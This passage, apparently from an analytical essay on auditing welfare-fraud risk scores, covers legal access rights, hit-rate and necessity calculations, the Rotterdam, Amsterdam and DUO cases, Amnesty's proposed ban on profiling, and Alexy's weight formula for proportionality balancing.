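An explanation covers only one person's score, so a claimant could receive a correct one without learning that the model flags single parents twice as often as other people. Claimants could pool their explanations, but those who volunteer are unlikely to be typical. An auditor needs the code, the training data, the outcomes of past cases, and logs of what the software and the staff did.

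Regulators have the widest access. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand any information it needs for its tasks, carry out audits and enter premises. Article 74 of the AI Act will give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. They will get source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess compliance and have found other checks insufficient.

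Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk AI can also ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if the decision is not fully automated, so a city could not avoid it by having a caseworker sign the decision.

| Material | What it reveals | Scored person | Regulator | Independent auditor |
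|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one score | Why this person got this result | Yes, under the conditions above | Yes | Only if the person shares it |
| Code and earlier versions | Whether the model works as described | No general right | Yes, with the AI Act's limits on source code | By agreement or publication |
| Training data | Which past cases shaped the model | Only their own data | Yes | By agreement |
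| Outcome data | How often the score was wrong | Only their own case | Yes, if anyone recorded it | By agreement or publication |
| Logs | Whether staff reviewed cases, and when | Usually only entries about them | Yes, if they still exist | By agreement |

The last column shows how much an independent auditor depends on the organisation's cooperation. Freedom of information laws may require public bodies to release some material, and CNAF published the code of its new model, but neither the laws nor the code gives an auditor reliable access to individual outcomes.

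Even a regulator cannot obtain records that do not exist, such as outcomes for people whom the city never investigated. Records can also disappear before anyone asks for them. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and section 37a requires the information behind an explanation to be kept for one year. The Austrian dispute had lasted more than five years by June 2026, so an auditor who expects a legal challenge should ask the city to preserve the model and its logs as soon as the audit begins.

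## Can suitability and necessity be measured?

An auditor who obtains outcome data can test suitability and necessity, which courts have mostly accepted without proof. Both tests are comparisons, so the results depend on what the auditor compares the score with.

### What the city's score achieves

Suppose 2% of the fictional city's 10,000 benefit recipients commit fraud. The score flags 60% of these 200 people and 8% of the 9,800 honest recipients. The city therefore investigates 120 fraudsters and 784 honest people, so 13% of the 904 people it investigates have committed fraud.

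The hit rate is low because honest recipients outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1. In general:

hit rate = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of recipients who commit fraud, t is the share of fraudsters the score flags, and f is the share of honest people it flags. If 20% of recipients committed fraud, about 65% of the people flagged by the same score would be fraudsters. A hit rate from one city is therefore a poor guide to the hit rate in another, even if both use the same model.

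A hit rate of 13% may still be an improvement. The table compares the score with random checks, assuming that an investigation always uncovers fraud where it exists.

| Method | People checked | Fraudsters found | Honest people checked | Honest people checked per fraudster found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 904 | 120 | 784 | 6.5 |
| Random checks, same number of people | 904 | 18 | 886 | 49 |
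| Random checks, same number of fraudsters | 6,000 | 120 | 5,880 | 49 |

The score finds 6.6 times as many fraudsters as random selection for the same number of checks. That is probably enough for suitability in court, given that the EU Court of Justice accepted air passenger screening in which at least five of every six matches were wrong. But random selection is a weak baseline. If the city's caseworkers already find 90 fraudsters by choosing 904 files themselves, the score adds 30 detections, compared with 102 over random selection.

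The hit rate is easy to measure because the city investigates everyone it flags. The detection rate, t, is much harder to measure because the city has to look for fraud among the people it did not flag. Suppose it checks 500 of those 9,096 people at random and finds four fraudsters. Scaling up gives about 73 missed cases and a detection rate of 62%. But because the estimate rests on only four cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 185 missed cases, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 86%. If a supplier's brochure claims "60% of fraudsters caught", an auditor should ask how many unflagged people were checked to produce that figure.

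### How past investigations mislead

Developers often train and test models on old investigations to avoid the cost of random checks. For example, two districts might each have 5,000 recipients and a fraud rate of 2%. Investigators check 1,000 people at random in the north and find 20 fraudsters, and check 200 at random in the south and find 4. If the developers count everyone else as honest, fraud looks five times as common in the north.

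They can remove that error by training only on people who were investigated, since the rate among them is 2% in both districts. But if investigators had chosen their 200 checks in the south by following up neighbours' tips, and had found 40 fraudsters, the south would look ten times as risky as the north because of how they chose their cases. Testing the model on the same records would repeat the mistake and make the model look accurate.

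The label can also mean something other than fraud. Investigators may record an honest mistake and a deliberate deception under the same code, and a model trained on that code learns to find both. The city then can't say that everyone it correctly flags committed fraud.

### Rotterdam

Rotterdam's welfare model had all of these problems. The city built it with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 recipients, referring people in the top 10% for investigation. The model selected about 1,000 people a year on average. Some had to hand in bank statements, and others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

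Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the model, its source code and its training data. The city had refused to release the training data but accidentally left them in the code of a web page that displayed charts. The version under study, from 2020 and 2021, combined 500 decision trees and used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

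About half the people in the training data were labelled as having an irregularity, whether deliberate or accidental, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The training data combined random checks with anonymous tips and themed investigations of groups such as young men in one neighbourhood. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. Yet age had by far the most influence on the score, so the strongest effect on young people's scores was based on very few examples.

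Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed its performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". These judgments are compatible if "50% more accurate" refers to the hit rate. Checking 1,000 people would then uncover about 315 irregularities instead of 210, a worthwhile gain for an office with limited staff. But a list of the top 10% with that hit rate would contain only 15% of all people with irregularities, along with almost 9% of those without any. The model barely separated the two groups. The fictional city's score separates them far better, at 60% and 8%.

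To test how the model treated different groups, the journalists copied the training data and changed one characteristic for everybody. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people when everyone was recorded as having poor Dutch as when everyone was recorded as proficient. In a similar test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Parents were heavily over-represented among high scores in the original data, but making everyone a parent of one child raised the number flagged by only 9%. Most of the difference came from other variables associated with parenthood.

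This method shows what the model responds to, but not whether that response is justified. The journalists had no outcome labels, so they could not check whether people with poor Dutch had more irregularities or whether the model made more mistakes about them. Some of the altered records may also combine traits that rarely occur together, such as being 60 and having a toddler.

In 2021, *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already identified one of these variables, low literacy, as a possible proxy for a protected characteristic. It also found too few safeguards against biased results. The city accepted all six recommendations. WIRED reported that the city paused the model that year after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had found biases it could not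 remove.

The city's plan for a replacement corrected the worst flaw in the evidence. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city explains that it had switched to random selection in the meantime and would train the new model only on the results of random checks from the previous five years. The official carrying out a check does not know how the city selected the person. This blinding matters for a fair comparison because an investigator who knows that a computer flagged someone may search harder and find more. Random checks and blinding would give Rotterdam most of what it needs to measure suitability properly.

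### Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its Smart Check model was meant to replace caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The model used 15 variables, none of them gender or ethnic background, and an algorithm that makes each variable's contribution visible. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam, an enforcement employee then checked the model's result.

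The city still had to train Smart Check on past investigations. More than half of the applications in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7%. The label recorded a caseworker's opinion that an application needed a closer look, and the city admitted that its staff interpreted the label subjectively.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained error counts for different groups and calculated four measures of fairness for the original model:

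| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By three of these measures the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more often wrong when the applicant was Dutch. The measures can disagree because, under the hit rate formula, two groups with the same t and f but different values of p must have different hit rates unless the model never flags an innocent person. The mathematics only rules out equality on all the measures when the groups' true rates differ and the model makes mistakes. A poor model can often improve on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when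 it describes every gain on one measure as a loss on another.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged in each group, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It reweighted the training data, for example by giving more weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared in the test data.

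Then the city used the model on live applications for about three months in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them to be warranted, but the model mostly increased their number, and the share that were warranted hardly changed from the old process. The city concluded that the system was still not fair and effective, as MIT Technology Review reported, and shelved it in November 2023.

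The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold was too low for ordinary applications. The city had trained the model on data in which over half the cases were worth investigating. Raising the threshold might have solved that problem. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as convincingly. The three-month pilot may have had too few cases in some groups, or the applicants may have changed.

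The pilot completely replaced the caseworkers' screening with Smart Check, so the city had no caseworker results for the same applications. Randomly assigning half of the applications to each method would have given a much better comparison. Lighthouse Reports had to rely on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

Even so, Amsterdam's experience is evidence that suitability can be measured. The city stated its goals, measured the results and stopped when the model missed those goals. Its fairness test on historical data gave the wrong answer, and only the live pilot revealed this. An auditor should therefore treat a test on old data as a reason to run a pilot, and leave suitability undetermined until the pilot's results are in.

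### Amnesty's case for a ban

Amnesty International thinks governments should stop trying to improve such systems. In June 2026 it called for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. The ban would cover simple rules as well as machine learning, and would apply even if a person makes the final decision (Amnesty International, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, 2026).

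Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) objects in principle to comparing hit rates with a random baseline, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had recommended in 2025. The most useful figures concern DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Its profile used age, type of education and distance from the parents' home to choose which students to check for incorrect claims. Between 28% and 39% of the students it selected had claimed incorrectly, compared with 3.6% to 3.8% in random samples. The education ministry called the profile effective, even after concluding that it was discriminatory.

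Amnesty raises several objections to that reasoning:

- More than 60% of the selected students had done nothing wrong.
- Marginalised groups bear most of the burden of wrongful checks.
- A correlation does not show that a characteristic causes fraud, and it may reflect earlier discrimination.
- Finding more violations is different from reducing fraud, which is usually the real aim.

It adds that fraud is too complex to predict well. It cites a 2020 project in which hundreds of researchers used 15 years of data to predict six life outcomes, such as eviction, and none of their models was accurate. It recommends that authorities consider random selection instead of profiling. A Dutch state committee on discrimination and racism made a similar recommendation in May 2026, after finding little convincing evidence that profiling works better.

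The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the agency checked roughly 2 or 3 innocent students for every incorrect claim it found with the DUO profile, and would have checked about 26 with random selection. The formula also contradicts Amnesty's argument that almost any targeted selection will beat random checks when fraud is rare. A profile does better only if it contains some information about violations, as DUO's evidently did. A profile based on the first letter of people's surnames would normally have t equal to f, so its hit rate would be the same as random selection's.

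This is also the basis of the best reply to Amnesty. Rotterdam argues in its impact assessment that a re-examination is a heavy burden, that the city cannot regularly interview all of its roughly 33,000 recipients, and that a good model spares people who are entitled to their benefits. The assessment also cites rulings by the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest Dutch court for most social security disputes, which let municipalities focus checks on higher-risk groups and use risk profiles under certain conditions, as long as the outcome does not discriminate.

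The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) supports a related point, warning that switching an algorithm off also carries risks and recommending checks for bias. But the auditors were writing about government algorithms in general, four years before Amnesty's report, and most of the systems they examined failed. Their findings are a reason to inspect each system individually, but do little to justify the ones in use.

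The reply does not answer Amnesty's point about who bears the burden. When the foundation Algorithm Audit tested DUO's three criteria, it found no statistical support for age or type of education. The only criterion that predicted incorrect claims, distance from the parents' home, also created the discrimination problem. It was strongly associated with a migration background, so the foundation judged it inappropriate. Investigating fewer innocent people overall does not excuse concentrating those investigations on one ethnic group. Under human rights law, a state needs very strong reasons for such a difference in treatment, and Amnesty notes that the EU Court of Justice has rejected purely budgetary ones.

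On the present evidence, Amnesty is right that few authorities have shown that their profiles work and are fair. It has not shown that none could, and its claim that profiling can never be accurate enough fits poorly with DUO's results. A legislature could still reasonably prefer a ban, either because it rejects group-based suspicion on principle or doubts that agencies will carry out the necessary tests. A ban would also be easier to audit, since the auditor would only have to confirm that no profile was in use.

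### Searching for a milder alternative

Random selection brings the argument to necessity, which requires a search for something that works as well as the score and intrudes less. The search has a simple formal version. Let D(s) be the number of fraudsters that score s finds and let ε be the share of detections that the city could afford to lose. The score fails necessity if there is an alternative, a, for which:

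1. a is less intrusive than s;
2. D(a) ≥ (1 − ε)D(s).

Suppose the city retrains its model without data on water use and missed appointments. The smaller model finds 114 fraudsters instead of 120 and still wrongly flags 784 people. It is less intrusive because the city no longer needs 10,000 people's water readings and appointment records, but the public bears the cost of six more undetected cases of fraud. If the city tolerates losing 5% of detections, 114 is enough, so the original score fails the necessity test. If it tolerates losing only 2%, the smaller model needs 118, so the original passes.

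The auditor should first check that the difference is real. If both models find the same 114 fraudsters and the original finds six more, the extra variables probably help. If instead the original finds 16 fraudsters that the smaller model misses, and the smaller model finds 10 that the original misses, the net difference is also six but could easily be due to chance. Totals can't distinguish these cases, so the auditor needs each person's result under both models.

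### Less discriminatory alternatives

A city that tests only one smaller model has made a limited search for alternatives. Researchers in the United States have studied such searches more systematically because of a rule in discrimination law. Under this rule, a lender whose policy puts a protected group at a disadvantage can defend it as a business necessity, but may still lose if another policy would meet the same need with a smaller disparity.

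Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun turned this rule into an optimisation problem in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). Their method looks for the linear model, one that adds up weighted variables, with the smallest disparity between groups. Disparity might mean the largest gap between groups' false negative rates. The lender's needs enter as hard limits on the model's overall error rates. The search can end in two useful ways:

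- It finds a model that meets the limits with less disparity, which proves that an alternative exists.
- It proves that no linear model can do so on the data at hand.

The second result is unusual because a failed search for an alternative doesn't normally prove that none exists. Tests of the method on real consumer finance data showed that lenders can end up with models that discriminate more than their business needs require. But a proof that no alternative exists covers only linear models that use the given variables, on that dataset. A lender could still do better with a decision tree or a new variable, such as a record of rent payments.

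Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas examined the limits of such searches in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). On data whose outcomes are already known, an alternative is almost always available. In the fictional city, an auditor could take last year's list, remove some honest people from the over-represented group by name, and present the result as a fairer model. It would lose no detections on last year's data but would be useless next year. An alternative must therefore perform well on data that played no part in its design. Even then, its future performance is uncertain, and the paper concludes that a purely numerical definition will not work. Someone must decide whether it was reasonable to expect the organisation to find and adopt the alternative.

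They also proved that the search is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. But they showed that simple, fast strategies can find good alternatives, though not necessarily the best ones, so the difficulty is a poor excuse for not looking. An auditor can reasonably ask for a record of such a search, though not for proof that it was exhaustive.

They also find that if the definition protects only the business's interests, the "less discriminatory" model can leave everyone worse off, including the disadvantaged group. A lender could narrow a gap in approvals by refusing more people from both groups. The fictional city could equalise its errors by investigating a larger number of honest people in the group it now investigates less. To prevent this, the auditor can add a limit that no group's false positive rate may rise.

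### Can the score do without some of the data?

European law has a similar test for data. The GDPR's data minimisation rule requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Asia Biega and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this for recommender systems in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020). They compared two definitions of data minimisation. Under the global definition, a company keeps the least data that maintains average performance across all users, while the per-user definition requires performance to be maintained for each user.

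The researchers found that average performance may fall only slightly when a system uses much less data, but that some users can lose far more than others. The same could happen to the city's recipients. The smaller model wrongly flags 784 people, as the original does, but they may not be the same people. If it clears 50 tenants and wrongly flags 50 single parents instead, the total stays the same while single parents bear a new burden. An unchanged total is therefore incomplete evidence until the city breaks down false positives by group.

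Bashir Rastegarpanah, Krishna Gummadi and Mark Crovella designed an audit for outsiders who can query a model but not see inside it. *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance* (2021) describes the method:

1. Replace one variable with the same constant value for everyone, such as the average water use.
2. Count how many of the model's predictions change.
3. Repeat this for other constants and for every other variable.

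If replacing a variable with some constant barely changes the predictions, the model probably does not need that variable. Each test requires queries, and the auditor may have a limited number, so the researchers adapted algorithms for the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must divide a fixed number of plays among several slot machines. Their algorithms use more queries on the variables for which the answer is still in doubt, and report the result with a stated level of confidence.

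An outside auditor can use this method without outcome data or retraining the model. Its main limitation is that, without outcome data, it measures a variable's influence rather than its usefulness. If replacing water use with the average changes whether 300 people are flagged, the variable looks necessary, even if the city finds just as many fraudsters without it. Testing one variable at a time can also mislead. When two variables contain nearly the same information, each may look unnecessary, but the model could perform badly if it lost both. For the city, the model retrained without water use and missed appointments is better evidence.

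Prakhar Ganesh and colleagues took up the problem again in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2025). They proposed a framework for choosing which individual entries to delete from a training dataset, so that the developer may keep one person's income and another person's age. The goal is to keep as little data as possible while a new model trained on it still performs almost as well as one trained on the full dataset. The researchers then attacked the reduced datasets, for example by trying to reconstruct the deleted entries.

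Deleting data protected privacy less than the amount deleted would suggest, because a missing entry can often be inferred from those that remain. If the city deletes water use but keeps household size, type of housing and address, someone may still be able to estimate water use fairly well. An auditor who counts deleted variables is measuring compliance with a rule about quantity. Showing that people are better protected would require a separate attack test.

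### How much loss is too much?

With these methods, someone still has to choose how much loss, or how much change in the predictions, is acceptable, and the law offers little help. The EU Court of Justice asks whether other means could reasonably achieve the aim "just as effectively". Taken literally, this allows no loss, so nearly any variable with some predictive value would pass. The word "reasonably" allows some leeway, but the court has never expressed that leeway as a percentage.

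Recent guidance for auditors has not settled the matter. ForHumanity's *Necessity Assessment*, a 2026 draft from a charity that writes audit criteria for AI, requires an organisation to show that no less intrusive means would have "comparable effectiveness". The organisation must also record the alternatives it rejected and repeat the assessment if the system later performs worse than one of them. An auditor can check both requirements from documents, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether 114 detections are comparable with 120.

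The fictional city cannot calculate the right tolerance either. The extra variables help to catch six more fraudsters but require monitoring the water use and appointments of 10,000 people, or about 1,670 people for each extra case. Many councillors would probably give up the data if each case involved €500, but they might keep it if the six belonged to an organised ring that steals millions, even though the measurements would be the same. Whether the harm that remains after this step is acceptable is a question for balancing, but setting the tolerance already requires part of that judgment.

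The city can at least make its choice of tolerance open to inspection. The council should set the tolerance before it sees the results, because an official who knows the loss is 5% can keep the score by setting the tolerance at 2%. It should also measure each loss against the original score, because five successive 5% losses, each measured against the previous model, would leave only 77% of the original detections.

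The list of alternatives is just as open to manipulation. An organisation that compares its score only with a worse one will always pass. In the Netherlands, more than a hundred municipalities used a simple spreadsheet and script called the *fraudescorekaart* to estimate benefit recipients' fraud risk. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes the tool's results as random and prejudiced. Almost any newer model would look good in comparison, so a fair test needs stronger alternatives.

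Someone also has to decide what counts as less intrusive. The smaller model could catch all 120 fraudsters if the city lowered its threshold, but it might then flag 40 more honest people. The city would use less data about everyone but investigate more people, and a formula can't determine which intrusion is worse. Random selection raises the same difficulty because it needs no profile and treats everyone alike, but to find 120 fraudsters the city would have to investigate 5,096 more honest people than it does with the score. Amnesty would consider the equal treatment decisive, while Rotterdam would cite the extra investigations.

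The list should also include having no score at all. The city could send all recipients a yearly summary of the income and household details it holds and ask them to correct any errors. This would catch few determined fraudsters, so it would fail if the aim were "to detect fraud". If the aim were "to pay people the right amount", it might do better than the score, because it could correct honest mistakes before they grew into large debts. The office that runs the score should not draw up the list or word the aim alone. The council could invite proposals from claimants' organisations and caseworkers, publish its reasons for rejecting any of them, and pay for a trial of the most promising one.

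## Can the balancing step be calculated?

If the fictional city finds no milder alternative to its fraud score, it must still decide whether catching 120 fraudsters justifies processing data on 10,000 people and investigating 784 honest ones. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), by the German legal theorist Robert Alexy, sets out an equation for such decisions, called the weight formula. Someone grades how much each side stands to lose and how good the evidence is, and the formula combines the grades into one number. An auditor can check the arithmetic in seconds, but it is harder to say where the grades come from and whether it makes sense to multiply them.

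### The weight formula

Alexy builds on a rule he calls the Law of Balancing: the greater the harm to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. The complete formula is:

Wij = (Ii × Wi × Ri) / (Ij × Wj × Rj)

Here i is the right that a measure limits, and j is the competing right or public interest. Each side has three inputs:

- Intensity (I): how seriously the measure interferes with the right or, for the competing interest, how seriously that interest would suffer without the measure.
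- Abstract weight (W): the importance of the principle apart from the case. Life, for example, outranks the general freedom to do as one likes. Many constitutional principles have equal abstract weights, which cancel out.
- Reliability (R): how certain the factual assumptions on that side are.

Intensity and abstract weight take the value 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. Reliability is 1 for certain assumptions, 1/2 for plausible ones and 1/4 for those that are merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure is justified. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, and Alexy explains in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* that the legislature is then free to adopt the measure or not.

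The intensity for the competing interest therefore covers only what would be lost by giving up the measure. If the city's caseworkers would find 90 fraudsters without it, the loss is 30 undetected cases, not 120.

A dispute over the satirical magazine *Titanic* shows how a court assigns grades. The magazine called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court awarded him DM 12,000 in damages, which the Federal Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with freedom of expression. It treated the first insult as moderate at most, because the magazine had given several people joking "born" names, including the federal president. With everything else equal, this gives 4/2 = 2, so damages for that insult were disproportionate. The court treated the second insult as serious because it was humiliating. This gives 4/4 = 1, and the court let the damages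 for that insult stand.

The arithmetic adds little here, because the case depends on the judgment that one insult humiliates a disabled person while the other is a joke in context. Alexy accepts this, and says each number stands for a proposition that someone must justify by argument, including moral argument.

### When the choice of numbers decides

The numbers matter more when the two sides differ in both seriousness and evidence. Suppose the abstract weights are equal, and the city's council grades the interference with recipients' private lives as moderate. That interference is certain, because the city processes their data. The council grades the loss from dropping the score as serious, but the evidence for that loss is only plausible, because the true detection rate could be anywhere from 39% to 86%.

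| Values for light, moderate, serious | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 (Alexy's scale) | (2 × 1) / (4 × 1/2) | 1: stalemate, so the city may choose |
| 1, 2, 3 | (2 × 1) / (3 × 1/2) | 1.33: the score is disproportionate |
| 1, 3, 9 | (3 × 1) / (9 × 1/2) | 0.67: the score is justified |

The council's grades and the facts are the same in every row.

Alexy could object to the second row, because he pairs the scale 1, 2, 3 with subtraction rather than division. He prefers a doubling scale because the power of a right grows faster than the intensity of the interference. In a version with nine grades, life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street scores 256 on the doubling scale but 8 by subtraction. That is a good reason to widen the gaps between grades, but it supports 1, 3, 9 as much as 1, 2, 4. The first row is a tie because one step in seriousness doubles the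 value and one step in reliability halves it, and Alexy gives no reason why the two steps should change the value by the same factor.

The choice of scale also affects what Alexy infers from a ruling. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis even though it considered the legislature's factual assumptions merely "maintainable", which corresponds to 1/2. Alexy infers that the court must have regarded the ban as at most a moderate interference with liberty, since the reasons for the ban could score no more than 4 × 1/2 = 2. With the scale 1, 2, 3, that maximum falls to 1.5, and the same ruling would imply that the judges considered a criminal prohibition a light interference.

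Light, moderate and serious are ordinal grades, which rank cases without measuring the distance between them. Multiplication and division need a ratio scale, such as length, on which "twice as much" has a meaning. Petersen, in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, doubts that anyone can construct such a scale for constitutional values, and warns that without one, an arbitrary choice of numbers can determine the outcome. Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, replies that balancing needs only a ranking, because it doesn't matter how much one side outweighs the other. In his view, Alexy's numbers merely illustrate a judgment.

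Borowski is right about most combinations of grades. With equal abstract weights, three grades of intensity and three of reliability on each side give 81 combinations. In 63 of them, one side is at least as high as the other in both intensity and reliability, so any scale that rises with the grades gives the same result. In the other 18, one side has more at stake and the other has better evidence, so the spacing of the numbers can decide the case. Disputes about scores can easily fall among these 18, because an authority knows that it is intruding but can often only estimate what it gains.

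An auditor can therefore test whether a balancing decision stays the same when the scale changes, and when each grade is moved by one step. The test also shows what further evidence is worth collecting. If the city checks more unflagged people at random and confirms the score's benefits, the reliability on the city's side rises from 1/2 to 1, and the score is justified on all three scales. If the checks instead show that dropping the score would be only a moderate loss, and the evidence is still only plausible, the score fails on all three.

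A German case on data screening fits the formula well. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court held that police may search large collections of personal data for possible terrorists only if there is a concrete danger, and that a general threat is not enough. If the intrusion and the threatened harm are both serious, the intrusion is certain, and a general threat makes the harm merely plausible, the result is 4 / (4 × 1/2) = 2, and the screening fails. A concrete danger lowers the result to 1. Changing the scale affects neither conclusion, because the intrusion and the harm have the same grade. Gorzoni uses this case in *Structuring balancing within rational standards?* to examine whether the formula can make balancing rational.

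The pass mark of 1 can also be disputed. *Una vez más*, a Spanish-language critique, objects that the laws of balancing only limit a decision-maker's discretion, whereas the formula turns them into rules about which side must win. A legislature could also demand a wider margin. Svarez, who drafted the Prussian code, wanted the hardship averted to be much greater than the harm done. A council that shared this view might require a result below 1/2, and the city's tie would then clearly fail.

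Another critique, *Alexy's Theory of Proportionality*, warns that people could choose the numbers that produce the answer they want. The council can make this harder by recording its grades, reasons and scale before anyone does the calculation. An auditor can check the dates to confirm that order, but they don't show whether "moderate" was the right grade for the intrusion.

### Can unlike things be compared?

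Some critics argue that privacy and fraud prevention are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. The US judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional scholar, argued in 2009 that proportionality gives a false appearance of neutral measurement, which hides the moral reasoning that decides cases.

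Alexy answers that judges compare how important satire and a sum of money each are from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. He adds that anyone who argues rationally about what the constitution requires already shares that point of view. Borowski finds apples and oranges a better comparison than lines and rocks, because fruit has a price per pound. But the parties disagree about how important a right is "for the constitution", so they have no equivalent of a shop's published price.

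Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a Brazilian constitutional scholar, makes a more modest defence, arguing that two things can be comparable without sharing a common unit. People can judge, without measuring either one, that a trivial gain in security does not justify a grave loss of privacy. Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher at Oxford, accepts that judges often face interests that nobody can weigh on one scale. He argues that their decisions need not be arbitrary, because someone has to resolve the conflict and can do so responsibly.

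These positions are closer than they sound. Borowski claims only that balancing yields a single rational answer in some cases, and da Silva's argument works best when a small gain is weighed against a large loss. Investigating 784 honest households to recover €2,000 in total would clearly fail the balancing test. If the city recovered €2 million, reasonable councillors could disagree about whether the investigations were proportionate, even if they agreed on every figure.

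One proposal avoids a common unit by expressing benefit and cost as percentages. Petersen describes a version by Christoph Engel, in which a court divides the measure's benefit by the greatest possible benefit and its cost by the greatest possible cost, then subtracts the second fraction from the first. For the city, the benefit might be 60%, the share of fraudsters the score flags, and the cost 8%, the share of honest people it flags. The score then passes, at +52 percentage points. But if the cost is the share of people whose data the city processes, it is 100%, because the city already processes everyone's data, and the result is −40 points. The result therefore depends on what someone chooses to measure. Petersen adds that the method assumes both values matter equally, which is doubtful when the public aim has no constitutional rank.

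Bernhard Schlink, a German constitutional lawyer, would have courts stop after the necessity step and skip balancing. An auditor could likewise report only on suitability and necessity and leave the balancing to elected politicians, who answer to voters for their value judgments. Petersen sees the appeal but points out that the political process tends to neglect minorities. A council may gain votes by being tough on benefit recipients, for example, so leaving the decision to the council is safer if a court can still review it.

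### Comparing without numbers

In *The Logic of Proportionality*, Sartor (2013) looks for ways to compare choices without numbers. A choice promotes a value if it realises that value more than doing nothing would, and demotes it if it realises it less. One choice is Pareto superior to another if it does better on at least one value and worse on none. To establish this, an auditor needs to know only the direction of each difference, not its size.

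The necessity step already works this way. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a ban on puffed-rice sweets that consumers might mistake for chocolate, because a label would protect them equally well and restrict producers less. The city could compare four options in the same manner:

| Option | Fraudsters found | Honest people investigated | Uses water and appointment data |
|---|---|---|---|
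| Current score | 120 | 784 | Yes |
| Smaller model | 114 | 784 | No |
| Smaller model with a lower threshold | 120 | 824 | No |
| A supplier's new model | 118 | 800 | Yes |

The supplier's model can be ruled out because the current score finds more fraudsters, troubles fewer honest people and uses the same data. None of the remaining three options beats another on every measure. Dominance can shorten the list in this way, but it will often leave the hardest choice unresolved.

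Sartor also assumes that values contribute independently to the overall good, though he admits this is questionable. In the city, for example, a wrongful investigation may do more harm to a tenant whose score the housing office has also seen. He further assumes that each gain in a value usually matters less than the one before, so a loss matters more when little of the value remains. An official who argues that a new data source hardly matters because benefit recipients have so little privacy left contradicts this assumption, and an auditor could ask the official to explain why.

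To go beyond dominance, someone must judge how large the gains and losses are. Sartor (2018) argues in *A quantitative approach to proportionality* that people can do this roughly without numerals, as when they see that one line is about twice as long as another. He cites research in which animals also add and compare quantities. If these judgments involve real quantities, they must obey arithmetic, and an auditor can check whether they do. Suppose the city says that a home visit is about three times as intrusive as a request for documents, but also that 100 visits are less intrusive than 200 requests. If intrusions simply add up, the two statements conflict, because 100 visits would be as intrusive as about 300 requests. The argument is weakest where it moves from lengths to values, because a ruler can correct a bad estimate of length but nothing similar exists for intrusiveness.

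Sartor also proposes that new decisions be consistent with earlier ones. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022), in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, show how to organise the comparison between a new case and earlier ones, using US trade secrets law. A party cites a precedent that shares factors with the present case. The opponent points to a counterexample or to a factor that weakens the analogy, and the first party may answer that another factor cancels out the weakening one.

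A claimant against the city could cite SyRI, where the model was secret and no independent body reviewed the combined data. The city might reply that it has published its code. The claimant could answer that publication does not replace independent review. An auditor can check that both sides have addressed every listed factor. But where no precedent settles which factors are stronger, Bench-Capon and Atkinson leave the judges to state their own preference. Courts have set few limits on the harm a score may do, so judges will often have to do this.

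### Ranking rights

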